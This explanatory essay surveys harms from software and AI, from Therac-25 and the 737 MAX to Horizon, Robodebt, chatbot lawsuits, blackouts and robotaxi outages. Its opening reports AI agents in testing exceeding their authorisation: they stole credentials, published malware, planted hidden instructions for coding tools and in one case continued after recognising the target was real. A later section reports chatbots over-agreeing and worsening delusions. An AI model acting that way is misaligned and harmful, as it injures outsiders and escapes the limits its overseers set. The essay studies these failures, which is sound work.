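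In the case Anthropic considers the worst of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that lost credentials as a result. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application. Anthropic mentions no physical harm in any of the cases. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

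These models roughly followed their instructions, which set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had no right to authorise an attack on a stranger's computers. The company classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view suits its interests, but it fits much of the evidence. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and carried on. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is rightly cautious about calling that progress, since three different accidents aren't a controlled comparison.

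Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often agents with internet access attack outsiders. The AI Security Institute found a much higher rate when it deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

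Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the Institute's agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to mislead AI coding tools and left behind accounts that later agents could use. One sequence of actions by Mythos 5 was the clearest case the Institute had seen of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained and possibly deceptive way without specific instructions to do so. The attempts failed, and the Institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison 2026). The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

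### Simulated attacks and real defenders

The Institute also tests how well AI models can hack simulated networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The simulation had no staff watching for intruders and none of the tools real companies usually use to block them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The result is better evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack than that real defenses would fail to stop it.

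Plenty of real networks aren't well defended. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of theirs when Anthropic phoned or emailed them. For organisations like those two, a simulation without defenders may be fairly realistic.

None of these agents controlled a machine that could injure anyone. To hurt people through a power plant or a refinery, an agent would have to get past the same layers of protection as a human attacker, including the spring-loaded valve. Developers are creating a more direct route by connecting agents to equipment. Anthropic has begun previewing a Model Hardware Standard, a specification meant to let agents operate devices safely in laboratories and factories. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after wrongly concluding that the real internet was a simulation. An agent that mistook a real robot arm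 for a simulated one might start it while a technician was inside the fence.

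## How has faulty or misused software harmed people?

Software can kill people without a robot, an intruder or an AI agent. It can send a wrong command to a powerful machine or give an institution false evidence against someone. With chatbots and image generators, the words or pictures a program produces can now also harm people.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 computer-controlled radiotherapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, cautions that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so we know only part of how AECL developed and tested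 the software.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a fairly weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target to make X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on while the target and filter were out of its path.

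This is what seems to have happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, although the patient needed "e" for electrons. Most of her patients had X-rays, so this was a common slip.
2. The program began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds had passed.
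4. One part of the program picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part, which set up the beam, checked for corrections only at the start of the eight seconds and missed it.
5. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

The prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered only a small fraction of the dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five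 months later. Within three weeks of his accident, she made the same quick correction for another patient, who died from an overdose to the head.

The operator could not have stopped the first dose. She might have avoided the second if the machine had given her better information, but the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors, so they read low. The centre's manuals didn't explain Malfunction 54. Harmless faults were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 of one kind on some days. The operator had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

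An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew its fuses three times a week by editing prescriptions in unusual ways, but no patient was injured, because separate circuits kept the beam off. AECL had left out many of these hardware protections when it designed the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner therefore consider it misleading to blame a single coding error, since complex software will always contain another one. A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, by letting the beam come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light.

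Most of the responsibility lies with AECL. Its safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima hospital later reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. These assurances may have done as much harm as the software errors, because hospitals kept treating patients with the machine.

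The Tyler centre's clean record was also misleading. The centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident, but by the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to six in a thousand patients. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, found the cause by working with the operator and practising until he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction.

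### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. Before each crash, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had designed MCAS to act when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so one bad sensor could trigger it.

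The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how one crew survived. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor, which gave false readings on the next flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, and the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

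The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it amid a confusing mix of alarms. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

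The Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing also assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds, which proved too optimistic, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

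By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the switches that had saved an earlier crew, and the Ethiopian pilots used them. But with the power off, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn it. They seem to have switched the power back on, and MCAS acted again.

Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The House committee's Democratic staff put more of the blame on Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, though some commentators blamed the pilots. At every airline, mechanics sometimes fit bad parts and captains sometimes leave things out of logs, and a designer should expect that. Boeing's decision to let a single sensor trigger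 such a powerful command seems the hardest failure to excuse. Boeing later changed how the sensors work with MCAS, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*.

The Therac-25's program contained coding errors, while MCAS responded to the reading it received as Boeing had designed it to. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents are of the second type, in which software meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong. Neither case involved AI. The Therac-25 ran on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and MCAS followed fixed rules.

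### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the UK's government-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when money was missing. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had not happened. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered this problem before the system went into use, according to the first volume of findings from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams.

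When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money, and many postmasters paid it from their own savings. The Post Office suspended thousands of them and often ended their contracts. In England and Wales, it also brought its own prosecutions between 2000 and 2013, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland relied on Horizon too.

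Postmasters had little chance of disproving Horizon's figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Williams has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting. A conviction for theft would probably mean prison, which a plea to the lesser charge might avoid, so innocent people had a strong reason to plead guilty. Each guilty plea must have made Horizon look more reliable.

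Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and many of them lost their reputations and livelihoods. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when he reported. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*, written for the Press Association, that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026. That averages about £120,000 each, although individual awards vary greatly.

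The number of deaths is less certain. The families of 13 people say their relatives took their own lives because Horizon showed a false shortfall. Williams lacked the medical evidence to decide whether that was the cause, but he considers it a real possibility. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. The Post Office did not challenge this testimony, and Williams had no power to rule on civil or criminal liability. Still, so many similar accounts make it very likely that the accusations did severe psychological harm.

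Faults in Horizon could produce wrong figures, but people at the Post Office decided to treat those figures as proof of theft. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived. Williams found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It later spent more than £100 million trying to stop postmasters from proving otherwise in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

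Some shortfalls were probably real, since postmasters and their staff make mistakes. But the Post Office could compare the accounts of all its branches, and a sudden rise in apparent theft among people with no criminal record should have made it suspect the computer. Fujitsu shares the responsibility because its employees knew of the faults. In June 2026, MPs complained that the company had still not said how much it would contribute to compensation, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

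### Robodebt

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The program was designed to divide that total evenly across the fortnights and compare the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June. They truthfully reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The program spread the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, so it showed A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. The person then owed a debt unless they could disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old.

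In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, far more than the "tens of thousands" of people in ANU Reporter's account. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. It repaid the money and, in September 2025, agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its published findings. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. The commission was confident that there had been other such deaths, but nobody had kept a count.

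The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income would probably need a change in the law. Officials went ahead without one. Before Robodebt, staff had used the same averages as a reason to look into a case, then asked employers for the real figures. Robodebt removed most of that checking because it cost money. Staff could do the arithmetic by hand, but automation let the government send the results to hundreds of thousands of people. Almost all of the responsibility therefore lies with the institution that chose the method rather than the people who wrote the code.

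Horizon and Robodebt both reversed the burden of proof. In each case, officials could follow the procedure without explaining why they trusted the computer, but had to explain any doubts. More accurate software would have reduced the number of victims, but an independent person with the time and authority to examine each disputed case would also have protected people from errors nobody had yet found.

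### Chatbots, suicide and delusion

Any harm from a chatbot's conversation depends on how a person responds, because the chatbot doesn't control a beam or an aircraft and can't prosecute anyone. This makes the cause of the harm much harder to establish.

Several bereaved families have sued chatbot companies. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

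Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in 2024. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

Other lawsuits concern delusions. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid belief that his mother was plotting against him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was working to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

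In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people were suicidal before they opened it, and some may have opened it for that reason. An estimated 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to a US government survey. If each of them mentioned it to a chatbot in one week of the year, the weekly rate would be about 0.03%, and if they mentioned it every week, the rate would be 1.4%. OpenAI's figure is between the two, so its users could be no more suicidal than anyone else. The figure is also consistent with a chatbot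 that makes some people worse and helps others.

It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, and about a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT weekly. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, tens of thousands of its users would probably die by suicide each year, and some would have discussed it with the chatbot. A court can examine one person's messages in detail, but it still has to judge what would have happened without those conversations.

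To measure a chatbot's effect on people, researchers need to compare similar people who differ only in their use of it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came fairly close in a four-week trial with 981 people, published in March 2025. Participants who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

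Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so there were probably more cases. But the notes give only a doctor's impression of the cause, and some patients would have become worse anyway.

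The causal claim is still plausible, especially for delusions, because developers have observed chatbots agreeing with people when they shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. The company said the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely or delusional people are likely to have. It later reported, based on its own assessment, that a newer model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations.

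Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the questions that clinicians considered least risky and did not directly answer the riskiest. All three were inconsistent on the questions in between. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the test provides little evidence about how the chatbots behave in conversations that last for months.

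People in despair could find encouragement in online forums long before chatbots existed, but a program that answers one person at any hour, remembers what they said and tends to agree with them requires modern AI. Its designers choose how agreeable it is and when it should end a conversation, so they are partly responsible even when the user was already ill. How responsible they are depends on the causal evidence, which is still weak.

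### Fraud and sexual imagery

Fraudsters misuse working AI software to write messages, imitate voices and fake video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes.

According to the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, more than 22,000 complaints involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost across all complaints. The share is uncertain because many victims can't tell whether a voice was artificial, and others may blame AI for an ordinary lie. Some of the $893 million would also have been lost without AI, since fake investments and fake romances were profitable long before it.

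Criminals bear most of the responsibility for fraud, but banks can sometimes stop it by delaying an unusual payment or calling the customer back on a known number. At Arup, a second check through a separate channel might have blocked the transfers, much as a second sensor might have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

AI has more clearly changed the production of sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect where its analysts looked, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 250 times. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF and its partners estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit fakes in the previous year. The estimate is based on surveys of children, who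 may not know about every fake or be willing to report it.

People could fake a sexual photograph with ordinary editing software decades ago, but it took skill and time, and almost no one could make a realistic video. Of the harms in this section, fake sexual imagery probably depends most on recent AI. The victim doesn't have to believe or do anything to be harmed. A schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her is harmed even if they all know it is fake.

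Designers have more control over requests to undress people in photographs than over fraud, because such requests are easy to recognise, while a fraudulent email can look like a legitimate one. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began making these requests to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition included people in swimwear, so the number of explicit images was smaller. In January 2026, after regulators in several countries objected, X restricted the feature and said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, limits it could have imposed before releasing the feature.

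## What happens to people when machines stop working?

In 2012, a commenter answering Munroe's essay argued that machines wouldn't need to attack anyone, because almost all human food depends on machinery that ploughs, cultivates and irrigates. If that machinery stopped even briefly, the commenter wrote, people would have to kill each other for food. The commenter also mentioned gas, electricity, petrol and money, and said machines could wipe out money by setting every bank balance to zero. Appel reprinted the comment in *Bugs In The Robot Revolution*, on the blog The Dish.

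The commenter is right that people depend on machines, but the harm would probably come more slowly than the commenter suggests. A tractor that won't start matters most at sowing and harvest, and people eat stored food between those seasons. Banks keep copies of their records, so permanently erasing everyone's money would be hard. A power cut is more urgent because it can kill someone within hours.

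### The first hours of a power cut

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. An expert panel found no single cause, according to *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

Suppose a woman who needs extra oxygen lives on the tenth floor of a block of flats in Madrid. If the power fails, her lift stops at once, and so does her oxygen concentrator, a machine that draws oxygen from the air. Home models typically have no battery, according to *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025). Portable ones run for two to eight hours on their batteries, and patients usually have a spare cylinder as well.

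A power cut may leave people in tall buildings without running water. In New York's 2003 blackout, buildings with more than six floors lost the pumps that supply their drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Food in a fridge stays safe for about four hours if the door stays shut. Shops that can't take cards can still sell bottled water for cash if staff are willing to add up by hand.

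If she calls an ambulance, the call goes through a phone mast running on batteries. In parts of Spain, calls to the emergency number didn't connect. The ambulance has to cross junctions without working traffic lights, and it can't easily refuel because most petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel. The hospital has a generator, so she will probably be safe if she gets there.

Many Spanish patients who depended on medical devices at home made that journey, and at least one woman died when her ventilator stopped. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that no ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Crews improvised by postponing non-urgent trips and monitoring their fuel, batteries and oxygen. Many people elsewhere are also at risk. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages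 affect health*.

Reserves and manual work delay the harm, but most reserves last only hours or days, and they all start running down at the same time. A hospital generator can run for weeks if somebody keeps delivering diesel, but after a few days every hospital, waterworks and phone mast in the region needs deliveries from the same tankers.

### How many people do short blackouts kill?

Officials usually count the deaths they can trace directly to a blackout. They reported eight in Spain and Portugal, four of which involved carbon monoxide or fires from things like generators and candles. They are less likely to count indirect deaths, such as that of an old man whose heart fails while he climbs the stairs because the elevator has stopped.

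Epidemiologists estimate the excess deaths from a blackout. They use data from earlier years to predict how many people would have died there on the same days without the blackout, allowing for the season, long-term trends and often the temperature. Then they subtract that prediction from the number who actually died.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily monitoring system to compare actual deaths with the number a model predicted. In the three days starting with the day of the blackout, 3,630 people died, 147 more than predicted. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The excess ranked twelfth among the 162 three-day periods compared, almost all of which had no blackout, so chance could explain it.

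In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used a more detailed model that adjusted for temperature. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with an interval of 28 to 300, and found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain falls to 72, and the true number could easily be zero. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

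The two teams counted largely the same deaths, so their similar estimates of 147 and 167 don't independently confirm each other. They also found the largest excess in different age groups, one among people aged 65 to 84 and the other among those 85 and over. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the official count of seven, but the number could be a few dozen or a few hundred.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, partly because alarm software had failed at an Ohio power company and its operators didn't know that power lines were going out of service. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) modelled deaths in New York City from 1987 to 2005. During the blackout, accidental deaths there rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, which came to about 90 extra deaths.

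New York City attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell estimated that the blackout caused 90 deaths, of which only 12 were accidents and 38 were from heart and circulatory conditions. They also found that the risk of death stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout had not just killed people who would have died within a few days anyway. The weather probably made things worse, because people lost their air conditioning when it was above 32°C, though this was not officially a heat wave.

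In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and power stations just as people turned up their heating. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. Journalists at BuzzFeed News used the excess-death method and estimated 702 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978.

Some of those people would have died even if the power had stayed on, for instance in crashes on icy roads. Others died of cold in homes that electricity would have kept warm. An excess-death estimate for the whole state can't separate the two groups.

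Researchers can better separate the effects of an outage from those of the storm by comparing people who went through the same storm with and without power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* did this for Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within seven days (confidence interval 5% to 47%). The comparison removes much of the weather's effect, though the homes that lost power may also have had the strongest winds. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, however, reported little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area.

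| Blackout | Length | Weather | Estimated excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | Very warm | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | Severe cold | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 |
| Spain, 2025 | About ten hours | Mild | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 |

The worse outages in the table were longer and came in harsher weather, so we can't tell from three cases whether length or weather mattered more. The Texas figure also includes many residents who never lost power, so the rate among those who did was presumably higher.

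### Hospitals without computers

A ransomware attack can leave a hospital without most of its machines even when it still has electricity. Criminals lock the hospital's files and demand money to unlock them. Doctors and nurses go back to paper, but they may not be able to see a patient's allergies, scans or blood results, and ambulances often have to go elsewhere.

It is hard to prove that a cyberattack killed a particular patient. In September 2020, a woman in Germany died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to drive to another city. Prosecutors investigated the attackers over her death but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. After an attack on a London blood-testing company in June 2024, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

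McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, looked for an average effect instead. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), they matched a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared the change in deaths at the attacked hospitals with the change over the same weeks at hospitals that were not attacked.

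They focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. This was sensible because an attack changes which patients arrive afterwards. If ambulances take the sickest patients elsewhere, the attacked hospital's death rate could fall even while its care gets worse. Patients who arrived before anyone knew about the attack should resemble those of an ordinary week.

Normally, about three in 100 Medicare patients admitted to hospital die there. During ransomware attacks, about four in 100 did. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

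That range is narrower than our real uncertainty. The estimate depends on a small number of deaths, and it leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed because an ambulance had to drive further. The attacks also affect nearby hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighbouring hospital group, and found that confirmed strokes there rose from 22 in the month before the attack to 47 during it. The true national death toll could therefore be well above 67, although the evidence doesn't suggest thousands.

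### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers that used its software. The update required the software to check 21 values, but another part of the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read from the wrong part of the computer's memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1% of the total. Many crashed again whenever someone switched them on, so they couldn't download a fix and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

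If each of those computers had had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crashing that morning, about eight or nine would have crashed. This was a common-cause failure, so a hospital's spare computers could crash along with the ones they were meant to replace.

CrowdStrike had sent out several earlier updates of the same type without trouble, but none had made the program check the 21st value.

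Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of about 2,200 American hospitals whose internet-facing systems they were monitoring. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care. CrowdStrike disputed the study. The study didn't measure whether patients were harmed, and nobody appears to have produced a reliable estimate of deaths. The ransomware findings make some harm plausible, but no criminal was trying to stop the hospitals from recovering, and most recovered much faster than they do from an attack.

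### Driverless cars that stop together

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the remote staff fell behind, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo blames this backlog for the delays, though experts who spoke to the press, as in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), had suspected a loss of mobile coverage.

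In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions, some of them unrelated to the signals. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to fetch it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

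*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

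Neither filing records an injury. SFMTA doesn't say what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance, and it warns that city staff were too busy to write everything down. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to send its cars notice of power outages.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, though there was no power cut. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That would be up to a tenth of the fleet, since Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

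Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis. The passengers could open the doors, but some were on elevated ring roads with fast traffic on both sides. One man stayed in his car because of the traffic, and his 20-minute trip took almost two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Another passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, the Chinese news portal Ifeng (August 2026) reported.

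A professor whom Wang interviewed thought the cars had probably lost their connection to Baidu's central computers. Ifeng (July 2026) states this as fact and says that the cars then followed a rule to stop where they were. But the financial news site FintecDaily (September 2026) notes that Baidu still hasn't published the cause, so the explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The service was back in a few outer districts of Wuhan by August. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that China had meanwhile suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide.

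The usual comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers count crashes or injuries per mile, which hardly change when many cars stop at once. Suppose that each of a city's 1,000 driverless cars stops dead in the road for an hour once a year. If the stops fall on random days, there are about three a day and other drivers go round. If they all happen in the same hour, an ambulance may have no clear route to the hospital, even though each car has still stopped only once that year.

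Crash records also leave out most of the people at risk. They would not include a patient who died while an ambulance waited behind a stopped taxi. Waymo's cars could have caused a death on 20 December without hitting anyone.

Stopping when in doubt is a reasonable rule for one car on a quiet street, but a poor one for hundreds of cars after an earthquake, a case the safety researcher Philip Koopman raised with Fortune. A regulator judging a fleet needs to know how many cars one fault could stop, how long people would take to clear them and which roads they would block. A draft Chinese standard would deal with part of the problem. According to Ifeng, it would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation safely without relying on remote staff.

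### A year without electricity

Claims about long blackouts involve much larger numbers. The best known is that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans. People often attribute this figure to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat from an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the country would produce such a pulse, which could damage electronics and power lines across a very wide area.

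The figure of 90% of Americans dying within a year of an attack comes from a novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book, then unpublished, at a congressional hearing in July 2008 and asked whether the figure was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could support roughly the remaining 10%, about 30 million people, as a rural economy, and he acknowledged that nobody had any experience of such a loss. People connected with the commission repeated the figure for years afterwards.

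Graham's reasoning assumes that the power stays off everywhere for a year, with few repairs and little help from abroad. It also assumes that no more people could survive than lived in an earlier farming society. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but it was exporting food and much of its good land was still unploughed.

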